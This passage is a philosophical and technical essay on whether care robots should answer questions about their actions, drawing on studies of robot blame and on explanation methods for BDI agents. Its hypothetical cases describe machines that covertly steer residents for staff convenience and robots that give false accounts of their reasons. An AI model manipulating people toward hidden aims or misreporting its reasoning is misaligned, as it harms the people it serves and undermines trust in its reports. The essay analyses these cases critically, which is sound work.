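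Tom wants strong sincerity from Carry, because whether he should confide in her again depends on whether she is really sorry. He mostly needs weak sincerity from NAO, but Kropf grants too easily that NAO has it. Kropf rules out conscious deception by the robot, partly on technical grounds, yet a robot can give a false account of itself without intending to deceive. That would happen if the part that composes its sentences had no access to the part that selected the stories. Researchers have to test whether a machine's reports match its workings.

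Kropf also suggests, citing Tigard's 2021 paper, that quick and objectively comprehensible explanations are too much to demand of AI. That is an odd claim in 2026, when chatbots produce fluent explanations of almost anything within seconds, but the difficulty is that those explanations may not be true.

### Responses, behaviour and reasons one can discern

While Kropf looks inside the robot for something that works like a reason, Sars (2022), in *Engineering responsibility*, starts from the people around it. On the "response-dependent" view he explores, people's practices of holding one another responsible at least partly determine who is responsible. If robots ever became fitting participants in those practices, engineers would have engineered responsibility itself. Kropf quotes Sars as saying that functional equivalents of the attitudes behind character and judgement could be a basis for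 answerability. But Sars is writing about future machines, and his argument focuses on accountability.

Sars remarks in a note that most viewers of *Star Wars* easily recognise when the bleeps of the robot R2-D2 are indignant. The example also shows the danger of relying on responses. The film-makers designed those bleeps to affect an audience, and a manufacturer could similarly give NAO a drooping head that makes Tom forgive it. So "fitting" has to mean more than that people do respond, and the extra condition can't come from their responses.

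In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue that some AI systems can be blameworthy in the attributability sense, because their behaviour can manifest a "quality of will". If they are right, NAO's disclosure might show that it puts lively conversation above Tom's privacy. Tom could then think badly of NAO, but he would still not have an explanation from it.

*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) leaves reasons out of its account of responsibility. In one example, someone breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to see the end of a match. The friend's resentment motivates him to keep future promises, but only to avoid resentment, and breaking the promise would have been wrong even if nobody had minded. Gogoshin concludes that praise and blame work largely as conditioning. People cannot observe one another's motives,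 they seldom ask for the reasons behind good behaviour, and when they ask about bad behaviour they tend to hear rationalisations. If a community in practice requires only that its members reliably follow its norms, a robot that does so is responsible too. Gogoshin concedes that robots cannot feel guilt, so blaming them would leave a "blame vacuum", and suggests that institutions should step in on behalf of the people robots wrong.

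Kropf's robot is answerable but not fully responsible, whereas Gogoshin's could be responsible even if it couldn't explain anything. But reliability is hard to judge from behaviour alone. Suppose NAO has kept Tom's secrets for a year. It may treat confidentiality as a reason to stay silent, or the subject may never have come up. Tom needs to know which before he tells NAO anything else, and he can't find out from its record of good behaviour.

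Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, bases agency on reasons rather than responsibility, which he thinks is really a matter of setting the right incentives. He counts behaviour as action if it has a physical or computational explanation and can also be reasonably explained by the reasons the agent gives for it. A mosquito's bite is not an action because it has only a biological explanation. A hiccup is not an action either, but holding one's breath to stop the hiccups is. His main example is a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. When its owner asks why, it replies that its joints are beginning to rust and washing up would make them worse. It also explains that its mechanic found the rust at a check-up and advised it to stay away from water until he could apply a coating. Hooker says that if the owner can routinely talk with the robot like this, she can rationally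 regard it as an agent, even if she could also predict everything it does from its program.

This comes close to what Mrs Adler wants, since the owner asks a follow-up question and learns something from the reply. But Hooker also requires that an agent's reasons still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acts in the same way. Lying for convenience does not meet this requirement, because nobody would believe the lies, so he does not count it as action. On that view, a carer who lied to Mrs Adler to save himself trouble would not have acted, and she would have no reasons to ask about when she most needs them. The dishwashing test works without this requirement, and without Hooker's conclusion that people owe such a robot respect for its autonomy and may not throw it out just because they want a new one.

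### Does a thermostat answer too?

Kropf's functional equivalents guide action, distinguish between alternatives and are available as explanations. The digital thermostat on Mrs Adler's wall has states that do all three. It compares the room temperature with the set temperature, turns the heating on instead of leaving it off, and displays "18 degrees, set to 20". Her comfort depends on it, so P2 also holds. The contrast between the two batteries applies too, since a broken wire would explain why the heating stayed off, whereas the thermostat acts on the low temperature reading.

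If we accept the result and say that thermostats answer a little, we learn almost nothing about a care robot by calling it answerable.

Complexity could be the missing condition. Hooker attributes to the philosopher Daniel Dennett the view that a machine becomes a candidate for agency only when its behaviour is too complex to explain mechanically. Whether a robot qualifies would then depend on who is judging, since the engineer who built it might be able to explain its behaviour mechanically when Mrs Adler could not. *Functionalism and Moral Personhood* describes a more practical test of Dennett's, in which people should credit a thing with beliefs and desires if they can successfully predict its behaviour by assuming that it is rational. By this test the thermostat is a marginal case, since its wiring diagram already lets people predict what it will do. But the test concerns what is convenient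 for the person making the prediction, and Tom wants an explanation from NAO.

Fluent speech does not show that a machine can answer for its actions either. If someone connected a chatbot to the thermostat, it would tell Mrs Adler that the evenings are getting colder and that older people feel the cold more, but neither fact would have played any part in turning on the heating. Hooker's robot could likewise have talked about rust when rust had nothing to do with what it did. The mechanic could confirm that there was rust, but not that it was why the dishes stayed dirty.

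A better test is whether the machine can weigh the concern behind an objection when it makes its decision. Suppose Mrs Adler complains that the warm air makes her cough. The thermostat has no representation of her or her cough, so somebody has to turn the dial. Now suppose that before NAO tells a story, it checks who told it the story and whether that person would mind, and weighs this against keeping the group entertained. Tom's complaint is then about something NAO already weighs. An engineer can test this by marking a story as confidential and changing nothing else. If NAO stops telling the story, its confidentiality counts against telling it. NAO could then truthfully report that it had no record of Tom's wish, or that it had one and gave it too little weight.

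This comes close to Smith's reduced requirement, and it lets us ask why NAO told the story instead of keeping quiet. It is a matter of degree, since a thermostat that also took account of humidity and who was in the room would be slightly more like NAO. It also leaves open whether NAO takes a consideration to favour anything in Sandis's sense. A philosopher who thinks this requires consciousness will still say NAO's considerations are only causes. But they are the causes Tom was asking about, and he can use the answer to decide what to tell the robot next, though he would need much more before it made sense to resent the robot.

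### Who stands behind the words?

Answering someone also creates obligations to that person, as saying things generally does. If a man tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, he is responsible to her for whether that is true. If he promises to mow her lawn and doesn't, she can complain in a way that a stranger cannot. Löhr asks in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* who has these obligations when a chatbot is talking.

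Most of the philosophers Löhr discusses think that when a chatbot makes a promise, a human being or a company is accountable for it, with the chatbot acting as a proxy. Philip Nickel calls it absurd to hold a computer system accountable for a promise. Butlin and Viebahn point out that a chatbot has no interests, so losing credibility cannot be bad for it. Löhr agrees with them about simple purchases. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes her the chocolate.

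But Löhr then imagines an "Alexa 2.0", a household companion sold with a warning in its manual that it will need about a year to adapt to its owner. It tells a user in Amsterdam when a film starts in Hong Kong, and promises to be more careful. It agrees to turn on the oven at six, but the user comes home to cold food. It promises to buy a new product and does not. Löhr argues that it makes no sense to resent the company, because the device is not defective, since making mistakes is part of how it learns, and the company may be unable to discover why it failed. Yet the chatbot does not seem able to owe anybody anything. He calls this a speech act responsibility gap. He thinks we must either broaden our notion of responsibility to include some chatbots, which he prefers, or conclude that they never really asserted or promised anything, which would leave us without words for what they do.

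Löhr lets the company off too lightly. It chose to sell a device that says "I promise", and a line in the manual about learning does not obviously cancel what the device later says. A hotel has to honour a receptionist's promise of a wake-up call even if the owner never hears of it. But the comparison also shows what Löhr thinks is missing with a chatbot. The hotel guest can complain both to the owner and to the receptionist who gave her his word, while a chatbot's user can complain at best to the company.

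The same gap can arise with the answers a care robot gives about itself. Its reply to "why did you say that?" is an assertion, and its reply to "what will you do next?" is close to a promise. Suppose the robot tells Mrs Adler on Monday that it will not mention her daughter again to keep her indoors, and on Thursday it does. If the home has promised to stand behind what the robot tells residents, the home has broken its word to her. If it has not, she heard what sounded like a promise, but nobody had made one.

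## Which machines should have to answer?

If the care home agrees to vouch for what its robot tells residents, it has to decide which of its other machines the promise also covers, including the lift, the telephone menu, the lounge screen and the pill dispenser in every room. A machine might have to answer questions about itself because it looks or sounds human, because people treat it as an agent, or because it sets its own subgoals and acts on them. A subgoal is a smaller aim that a machine adopts to achieve a larger one. For example, a robot tasked with keeping residents safe might set out to keep Mrs Adler indoors.

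### A human face or voice

Inspectors could apply a rule based on appearance before a product went on sale, by looking at the product and listening to it. But the rule would also cover a museum's waxwork innkeeper that plays a recorded welcome whenever someone walks past. The innkeeper has a face and a voice, but a visitor couldn't usefully ask it anything.

The same rule would miss the pill dispenser, a grey box with a small screen. Suppose the dispenser has learned that Mrs Adler takes her sleeping pill an hour earlier if the message on the screen mentions how badly she slept the night before. When she takes it earlier, the staff have a quieter evening. The dispenser has no face or voice, but it still steers her towards an aim she cannot see, which is the worry behind the demand for answers.

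Appearance is also a poor guide to whether people see a mind in a machine. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed each of 180 people in Britain a picture of one of three robots: a Toyota machine with a gripping arm, the small humanoid NAO, or Nadine, which looks very much like a woman. The participants read about household tasks the robot had done and wrote the explanations they would expect from it, 1,800 in all. Of these explanations, 64% referred to a mental capacity, usually perceiving, thinking or wanting, for the Toyota robot, compared with 72% for NAO and 74% for Nadine.

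That is a weak trend (a rank correlation of 0.18), and Kopecka and Such call their study exploratory. They also counted generously, taking "The fridge was empty" as a sign of perception and "To keep the plant healthy" as a sign of desire, though a technician could say either about a machine he considers mindless. Still, by the same count, people gave almost as many such explanations for a machine with hardly any human features as for an artificial woman.

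A robot's appearance may matter more once something has gone wrong. *When robots appear to have a mind* (Van der Woerdt and Haselager, 2019) summarises studies in which Bertram Malle and colleagues showed people drawings of agents facing moral dilemmas and asked them to judge the agents. People blamed a humanoid robot about as much as a human being for a decision that broke a social norm, but blamed a mechanical-looking robot much less. If the duty to answer also depended on appearance, a manufacturer could avoid both the blame and the questions by removing the robot's face without changing how it persuades people.

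### What people treat as an agent

A rule could instead depend on how people respond to a machine, whatever it looks like. Such a rule would cover some very simple machines. *On depicting social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023) discusses a driver who begs or scolds a car that will not start, but nobody thinks the car should have to answer him.

A rule that covered only machines people treat as agents would also leave out the screen in the lounge. Suppose the software that selects its notices has learned that showing a picture of cake at three o'clock keeps residents from going out when the home is short of staff. The residents think the screen is just a noticeboard, so nobody treats it as an agent. Under this rule, the better a machine's aims were hidden, the less likely it would be to have to answer questions.

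It isn't clear what counts as treating a machine as an agent. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (Datteri, 2024) distinguishes several stances a person may take when she says that a robot wants something. She may think that it really has desires, that it has them only within a kind of story, or that "wants" is a loose word for something in the machinery. She may also have no view, or talk this way only because it helps her predict what the robot will do. If the rule covered only people who really believe in the robot's desires, Mrs Adler would lose her claim to an answer because she sensibly doesn't believe in them.

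Experiments on these responses give further reasons for caution. In van der Woerdt and Haselager's study, 63 people watched videos of a NAO robot failing at seven tasks. In one, it had to put a toy giraffe in a box. Half of the participants saw the giraffe slip from its hands, which looked like a lack of ability, and the others saw the robot grasp the toy properly and throw it away, which looked like a lack of effort. On a scale from 1 to 5, the robot scored 2.80 for agency when it seemed not to try and 2.12 when it seemed unable. The scores for blame were 2.04 and 1.55.

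A small change in movement made people see more agency, but even the higher figure for blame is near the bottom of the scale. Participants were no angrier with the robot that threw the toy, and no keener to put it away. Van der Woerdt and Haselager also point out that the throwing robot was less predictable. When they controlled for this, the difference in blame disappeared.

In *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021), people judged a robot much more like a human being when they read about it in a story. A hotel guest asks the receptionist, Ken, whether he can speak to the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, so he says she is not in the hotel. Some of the 333 American participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, others that he was an advanced robot. When his statement was false, 92% said Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. In another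 version, the manager has gone out without Ken's knowledge, so he accidentally tells the truth. In that case, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also blamed the robot about as much as the human.

Kneer concludes that the ordinary concept of lying applies to robots just as it does to people, at least in this setting. But the story says that the robot can take its own decisions and "thinks" the manager is in her office, so participants didn't have to decide whether a machine could have a belief. With a real robot, whether it had beliefs would be the first thing in doubt.

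*Children's Psychological and Moral Attributions to a Humanoid Robot* (Lopez-Mobilia, 2015) used a real robot, a NAO called Robbie, which punched over a tower of blocks while a child watched. The 67 children, aged five and seven, had heard that another child was saving the tower to show to friends. About half of them saw a Robbie that seemed to move by itself. The rest saw an adult holding a controller cabled to the robot, and she told them she was making Robbie stand up and walk.

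The children then rated how much the robot, Robbie, and the adult were each to blame, on a scale from 0 to 3 that combined fault, badness and whether each should get into trouble. The adult scored 1.68 when she held the controller and 0.35 when she did not, so the children understood what the controller was for. Robbie scored 1.60 when she controlled it and 1.75 when she did not, a difference that was not reliable. Of the 34 children who saw the controller, 27 held both the robot and the adult at least partly responsible.

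Adults can also blame a robot they have met. Van der Woerdt and Haselager report a study by Peter Kahn and colleagues in which a robot wrongly scored people's performance in a game and cost them a $20 prize. Sixty-five percent of those participants held the robot morally accountable to some degree.

A machine's reputation can matter as much as its behaviour. In *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* (Maier, Leonhardt and colleagues, 2025), 60 people looked at photographs of robot faces online and heard invented stories about what the robots did. One robot taught social skills to people with autism, for instance, and another reported children to the secret police. Participants had rated the faces as neutral before the stories, but afterwards they saw more negative expressions on the robots with bad histories.

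Another 30 people learned such stories and then looked at the photographs while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The bad stories changed a response linked to face perception, between about 130 and 180 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and a later one linked to evaluation. They did not measurably change a fast emotional response that similar stories affect when the faces are human. Participants also rated the robots with bad histories as acting more intentionally. Maier and colleagues infer that people quickly read intentions into a robot's face but are less moved by them than by a person's.

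Together, the studies show that people readily blame robots and see intentions in them, for reasons that have little to do with how the machine decides. The children blamed a robot that an adult appeared to be steering, and false gossip made identical photographs look more sinister. A duty to answer that depended on such reactions could start because of a rumour and end once residents got used to the machine. The people who saw the videos, stories and photographs couldn't question a robot, and the children only watched Robbie, so those experiments don't show whether people who blame a machine also want an answer from it.

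Kneer raises a different worry, that people who use a lying robot may seem less blameworthy than they are because some of the blame falls on the robot. Lopez-Mobilia's results give this some support. Among the children who saw the controller, those who credited Robbie with more thought blamed the adult less. This is a correlation among 34 children, but a care home that let its robot speak for it might also be blamed less.

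### Machines that choose their own steps

The third rule depends on what the machine does, and it fits the recent AI agents that Baum and colleagues describe. It is also the only one of the three rules that would cover both the pill dispenser and the lounge screen, if their software found those methods on its own.

But it would also cover a chess program, which may try to win a pawn as a step towards winning the game, and a robot vacuum cleaner that stops to recharge before finishing the hall. Neither is trying to influence anyone's choices outside the task.

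The rule would leave out a care robot with a fixed script, because it sets no subgoals. Suppose the manager has written a line about families often ringing at dusk, and the robot recites it to any resident who puts on a coat after four o'clock. Mrs Adler hears much the same remark as before and has the same reason to wonder about it, but now the manager can tell her exactly why she heard it, because he chose the words and knew their purpose. She loses little if the robot can't explain itself, as long as she knows to ask him.

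These cases suggest a narrower rule, that a machine should have to answer when it chooses for itself how to influence a person. The dispenser, the screen and the robot that learned to mention the daughter all do this. The waxwork, the car, the chess program and the vacuum cleaner do not. Nor does the scripted robot, whose manager should answer instead. The original demand concerned machines that *seem* to form goals of their own, which would include lifelike machines that, like the waxwork, make no such choice, and would exclude the screen.

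A resident cannot see for herself whether a machine selects its means, so the maker or the home would have to establish this beforehand. They could use a version of the test for NAO and Tom's secret, changing one thing the machine has recorded about a resident, such as how often her daughter rings, and checking whether it then speaks to her differently. Some cases will be borderline, such as a dispenser that alternates between two messages and keeps the one that works better. It seems wise to require answers from these machines too, because a machine that does so little needs to give only a short answer, such as "This message got you to take your pill sooner than the other one did."

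The impression a machine makes still matters, but for a different purpose. People who take a robot for a friend may never think to question it, or may believe whatever it says, so the home has reason to tell them that they can ask and to take particular care over how the robot words its answers.

### The character and the machine

Clark and Fischer argue that social robots are depictions of social agents, much as an actor on a stage depicts Hamlet. They think this explains why people can be so attached to a robot, or so angry with it, while knowing it is a machine. A NAO robot is a plastic object, which they call the prop, and it presents a character that can talk and listen. The prop and the character need not match. NAO's "ears" are loudspeakers, and it "sees" through cameras in its forehead and mouth, but people ignore this and talk to its face.

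Their critics reply that this isn't how people experience robots. Eng, Chi and Gray argue that people see robots as real social agents, especially when interacting with them. Orgs and Cross cite the case of a robot called Smooth, which offered a woman named Beth a glass of water. Because Beth took the glass, in their view the interaction was genuinely social and Smooth was a genuine social agent.

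Clark and Fischer answer that real feelings and real results are what their account predicts. People cry at films, and owners of the robot dog Aibo describe it as part of the family. Clark and Fischer also argue that if people see a robot *as* a real agent, it cannot be one. That does not follow, since a jury can see a man as guilty when he is guilty. And because they define a genuine social agent as a living being, no robot could qualify, however it behaved. The critics also have a point about consequences, since nobody bleeds when the actor playing Hamlet stabs Polonius, but Beth got her water and Mrs Adler really did stay indoors.

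The distinction between character and prop is still useful for questioning robots, even if the theory is wrong about what people experience. Suppose an audience member could ask why Hamlet stabbed the man behind the curtain. Hamlet might say that he took him for the king, while Shakespeare would say something about the plot. Both could be good answers, but they answer different questions.

If Mrs Adler questions the character, it may tell her, "I was worried you would catch cold." That answer may fit the kindly companion the designers had in mind, even if no part of the machine was concerned about her health. If she questions the makers, they can tell her why they gave the robot a gentle voice and what they built it to do. But they may not be able to tell her why it mentioned her daughter, because the robot, like Matthias's lift, may have learned to do that after it left the factory.

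The comparison with the theatre fails here because nobody intended the line about the daughter. Clark and Fischer say that people interpret a depiction partly by what they believe its creators intended, and a playwright or puppeteer intends each line. Mrs Adler needs information about the prop, meaning the records and settings that led to the remark. The character's voice can deliver that information, as a newsreader delivers news she did not gather, but the content should not come from the character's supposed feelings. The makers still have to answer for creating such a character, and the home for putting it in the lounge.

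### Leaving out the human features

It might be simpler not to build machines that seem human. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for something close to this in his 2023 *Atlantic* essay, *The Problem With Counterfeit People*. He compared AI systems that pass for human beings with counterfeit money. Forged notes harm more than the people who accept them, because they weaken everybody's trust in money, and he thought counterfeit people would also weaken the trust on which a free society depends. He wanted the law to punish anyone who makes them or passes them on, and he proposed a kind of watermark so that people could detect them.

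The great advantage of this over questioning robots is that nobody would have to rely on what a machine says about itself. But Dennett's analogy applies only to machines that people mistake for human beings. Toy money is not counterfeit, and neither, in his sense, is a plastic robot that everyone in the building, including Mrs Adler, knew was a robot.

Going further and removing the face and voice would probably weaken the impression of a mind but not eliminate it, since Kopecka and Such's participants expected mental explanations even from the robot with the gripping arm. Removing them also wouldn't stop the pill dispenser. And it would disadvantage some residents, since a person who can no longer read a small screen may depend on a machine that speaks.

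A milder proposal than Dennett's came earlier, from a group of experts that Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council brought together in 2010. Under the fourth of the group's five principles of robotics, designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and "their machine nature should be transparent". The group accepted in its commentary that a robot may sometimes give an impression of real intelligence, as with toys that comfort people who cannot look after a pet. But it said that anyone who deals with a robot should be able to find out what it really is, and perhaps what its makers built it to do.

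Transparency will not do very much if it means only that people know a machine is a machine, as some disclosure laws require. Almost all the children in Lopez-Mobilia's study agreed that somebody had built Robbie, but they still credited it with more of a mind than a computer or a car and held it responsible for the tower. Adults may do better, although Aibo's owners also knew they had bought a robot.

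The group's remark about what a robot is built to do gives more support for questioning robots. A resident who can find out that the robot's job includes keeping people indoors after dark has part of the answer to "what are you trying to achieve?" But a leaflet would satisfy the principle on this reading, and a leaflet cannot tell her what the robot has learned about her since it arrived. The home could adopt both Dennett's remedy and the British one, using a robot that nobody could mistake for a person, and still owe Mrs Adler an answer about her daughter.

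### When the robot says "I"

Requiring robots to answer could make the problem worse. A robot that replies "I mentioned your daughter because I wanted you to stay inside" seems more like a person than a robot that says nothing. If people then see more of a mind in it, they may trust it more than they should, or blame it instead of the home.

None of the experiments compares answers with and without the first person, so the size of its effect is unknown. Some indirect evidence suggests that an answer's content matters as well as its grammar. Clark and Fischer note that people stay absorbed in a depiction while it runs smoothly, but that an inconsistency, such as an actor forgetting his lines, draws their attention back to the physical object. An honest answer might have a similar effect. Suppose the robot said, "I have a setting to keep residents indoors after dark. When I mention your daughter,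 you stay in on nine evenings out of ten." Few people would mistake this for a friend talking, even though the robot says "I" and "my" as a person would.

"This unit was worried about you" avoids the first person but still attributes a feeling to the robot. A rule against claims of worry, fondness or regret would therefore do more good than a rule against the first person. It would rule out few of the explanations people expect, since only four of the 1,800 that Kopecka and Such collected mentioned a feeling. They suggest that less human-sounding explanations might help where a robot's looks lead people to overestimate what it can perceive or understand. They add that the explanations people expect may not be the ones they prefer or find most useful.

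Even a matter-of-fact answer could lead people to blame the robot if it mentioned no one else. The robot in the lounge could avoid some of that blame by naming the people responsible for its instructions. It could tell Mrs Adler that the manager, Mr Hale, turned on the setting in October, that he can turn it off, and that he is in his office until six.

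## How can a robot be built to answer questions?

The robot can tell Mrs Adler about Mr Hale's setting only if it has recorded the setting and can find the record when she asks. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance what it will store, based on what people are likely to ask.

### What people ask

For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions for household robots from 100 people. The participants watched short videos of robots doing chores, such as folding a shirt or cooking shrimp, and read reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. They then wrote questions they would want the robot to be able to answer, and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. One researcher sorted the questions into twelve categories. A second person sorted a sample of 96 and agreed with the researcher on 79% of them.

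The last column of this table marks the categories that touch on the proposal's three subjects.

| Category | Share | Example | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | "Did you power off the washing machine?" | Goals, in a few cases |
| Abilities | 12.6% | "Can you wash the dishes for me too?" | |
| How well the task went | 10.7% | "How easy did you find closing the cupboard?" | |
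| Why | 9.8% | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" | Knowledge and goals |
| State of the surroundings | 8.1% | "What items do we have to make a meal?" | |
| Time | 6.5% | "How long did it take you to tidy the room?" | |
| How the robot knew | 6.4% | "How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes?" | Knowledge |
| Mental state | 6.2% | "Did you enjoy the task?" | Knowledge and goals, in part |
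| Possible problems | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" | |
| How the robot decided | 5.4% | "How did you pick the lunchbox items?" | Knowledge and goals |
| Future actions | 4.3% | "Will you dry the dishes after washing them?" | Intentions |
| Technical details | 2.7% | "Do you need to be charged?" | |

Only 16 of the 1,893 questions were about the robot's goal, and 29 were about what it would do next. That is understandable because someone who has told a robot to fold the laundry already knows its goal, but Mrs Adler did not give the robot its goal.

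Participants gave the highest ratings to questions about possible problems, with an average of 4.01. "Why" questions (3.58) and questions about mental states (3.53) scored lowest. None of the videos shows a robot trying to persuade anyone, so these low scores may not count against requiring robots to explain themselves. People may care little why a robot put the eggs in the fridge but a great deal why it mentioned their daughter while trying to persuade them.

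The ratings show that a robot needs more than a record of past events. It can't answer "What would you do if I fell?" by looking up what it has already done.

People's questions also depend on how they learned what the robot did. After reading written reports, people asked about the details of what it did in 36% of their questions, compared with 16% after watching videos. Mrs Adler saw what happened and wants the reason, whereas her daughter, who hears about it the next morning, might first ask what the robot said.

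Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without access to the robot's records may make up its answers. So the robot needs records of its decisions as well as a way to talk about them.

### How a BDI agent finds its reasons

Such records are easiest to get from a BDI agent, a program that makes decisions using explicit records of its beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief here is only a stored statement, such as "the dishwasher door is closed". Desires are goals, and intentions are plans the program has adopted.

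*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) describes how such a robot selects its plans. Each plan in its library has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. When an event matches the trigger, the program checks the condition against its beliefs and adopts the plan if the condition holds. A step can call up a smaller plan.

In their example, a user asks a robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher. The robot is close to the table where the cups are, but it drives to the dishwasher instead. If the user asks why, the program can work out an answer as follows:

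1. It finds the intention behind the action. Driving to the dishwasher is a step in a small plan for opening the dishwasher if necessary.
2. It traces that intention to the goal. The small plan belongs to a larger one for storing used cups, which the robot adopted because the user asked it to.
3. It looks up the beliefs that selected the plan. The robot had a record that the dishwasher door was closed.
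4. It chooses what to say. "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going to open it" leaves out the cups, since the user knows about those.

The first three steps mostly involve looking things up. As Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, a BDI agent typically keeps a log of its past mental states and actions, and the program selects from it when somebody asks a question. The fourth step is harder because the log usually contains far more than the person asking wants to know.

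Wang and colleagues asked 33 people from universities to rate how useful they found different explanations of surprising robot behaviour, from 1 to 5. Explanations that gave the circumstances relevant to the decision scored 4.38 on average. A long list of the robot's current beliefs scored 3.88, and a list of its current intentions 3.34. An explanation that gave only the overall goal scored 1.59. The sample is small, but the gap is very large, and it suggests that Mrs Adler would not find "I am trying to keep you safe" very useful, because it gives only the robot's goal.

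The same study deals with when a robot should explain itself without being asked. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale more than tripled the odds that a participant wanted an explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore give the robot a list of which actions a user expects to follow which. If its next action is not on the list, the robot explains it, then adds it to the list to avoid repeating the explanation.

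That seems sensible for dishwashers, but it would work badly for persuasion. A remark that a daughter may ring is not surprising. The more natural a persuasive remark sounds, the less likely it is to trigger an explanation, so Mrs Adler needs to be able to ask for one herself.

### Why this and not that?

People who ask "why?" often have an alternative in mind. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, imagine a user who asks a robot for a cold fizzy drink, sees it head for the pantry, and wants to know why it is not going to the refrigerator. The robot might reply that his younger brother drank the cold one that morning, or that it is leaving the cold one for him to take out later. The first reply gives the circumstance that led to the action, and the second gives its purpose.

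Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shows how a program can use the alternative to shorten its answer. His agent wants coffee. It can get poor but free coffee from the kitchen, which requires a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. It can get better coffee in Ann's office if she is there, or buy good coffee from a shop. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. Asked why it fetched its card, it has six reasons to give:

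- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- A staff card was available.
- Its own card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.
- It prefers using its own card to using a colleague's.

Suppose someone asks why it fetched its own card *instead of a colleague's*. Either card would have led to coffee from the kitchen, so the reasons for choosing the kitchen cannot explain the choice of card. The program finds the point in the plan where the two options separate and discards the reasons that apply equally to both. The remaining reasons are that its own card was available and that it prefers to use that one.

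If the questioner does not name an alternative, the program works out which other actions it could have taken at that point. It then keeps every reason that helps explain why it did not take at least one of them. Winikoff tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated sets of plans. Once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons, the typical contrastive explanation no longer grew with it.

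The method leaves out whatever the two options have in common, on the assumption that the questioner already accepts it. This is risky when a robot is trying to persuade someone. If Mrs Adler asks, "Why my daughter, and not just the cold?", the program would leave out the goal of keeping her indoors, because both remarks serve it. She would learn why the robot chose one remark over the other, but not that it was trying to persuade her. A persuasive robot should therefore also state the shared goal, at least the first time someone asks.

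Winikoff also tested the explanations on people. After he removed careless and inconsistent responses, 104 participants remained. They read about a robot making pancakes and a drone helping with search and rescue, and received full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Those who read contrastive explanations trusted the systems about half a point more on a five-point scale than those who read full ones. But when participants compared the two kinds side by side, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two of the six scenarios, preferred the full one in two, and had no clear preference in the other two.

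Explaining did not raise trust compared with saying nothing. In two scenarios, people who received the full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who received none. In one of these, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula and explains that the first side is ready, that it wants to cook pancakes, that it wants to make pancakes and that it has a spatula. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce confidence, and most of this one was also unnecessary.

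Readers' doubts in the other scenario may have a different cause. A drone accepts a request to guide a rescuer but flies towards a charging station because its battery is low. In its full explanation, it says it has received no new requests, which might have reminded readers of the one it had just accepted. If so, their doubts were reasonable.

Trust is a poor measure of success for a robot like Mrs Adler's, because if the robot has been steering her for the staff's convenience, a good answer should make her trust it less.

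### Keeping the records

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry a device like an aircraft's flight data recorder. They called it an "ethical black box" because they thought it would be irresponsible to use social robots without one, though the device makes no ethical decisions itself. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts an open standard for what it should contain.

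Each box begins with a record that identifies the robot and its maker and gives the name and contact details of a responsible person. The records that follow each have a date and time, and can cover the robot's movements, sensor readings, camera images, the commands it receives, its replies and its decisions. The draft suggests recording movements every two seconds, images every ten seconds or less often, and commands whenever they occur. In one sample record, a wheeled robot turns left, and the entry gives the reason as "obstacle detected".

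A recorder like this can fill gaps in witnesses' memories. For example, *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes a staged accident in which the recorder showed that a home robot had lost its network connection and asked aloud for help.

But the draft standard makes it optional to record what the robot senses, what it says, and the reasons for its decisions. A care robot could meet the standard without recording why it spoke. New records also replace the oldest ones when the memory is full, so the box might still hold the remark about the daughter but no longer have records from the weeks when the robot learned that such remarks work.

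The draft also lists answering "Why did you just do that?" as a use of the box. According to a footnote, this conflicts with the principle that data should flow only from the robot to the box, so that recording cannot affect how the robot behaves. To answer from the box, the robot would have to read it. A separate program could answer from a copy of the records without affecting the robot's controls.

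Kunze, Gunes and colleagues, in *Towards Explainable and Trustworthy Collaborative Robots through Embodied Question Answering*, propose a system at Oxford that would let people question a robot about its stored episodes. It stores facts in a knowledge graph, a network that links people, things and events. When someone asks a question, the system does three things:

1. It matches what the question mentions to entries in the graph and extracts the part of the graph around them.
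2. A neural network designed for such graphs works out which of those facts matter.
3. A language model turns the result into an answer.

The system also stores the conversation so a person can ask follow-up questions. In an invented example, an investigator asks a factory robot what it was doing between ten and eleven last Monday, and then whether it saw anyone. The robot replies that somebody entered the workspace at 10:29. When the investigator asks about unusual forces on its arm, it says they occurred at 10:34.

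The designers can also limit which graphs the system searches, depending on who is asking. A care home would need this, since Mrs Adler's neighbour should not be told when Mrs Adler's daughter rings. Kunze and colleagues admit they cannot easily guarantee that the language model reasons properly from the facts it receives.

Robots can already answer simpler questions in this way. *Learning to Live* (2026) describes one that could tell a user where it had last seen his jacket and show him the picture. The test had six questions, all about people, objects, times and places, and none were about why the robot had done something.

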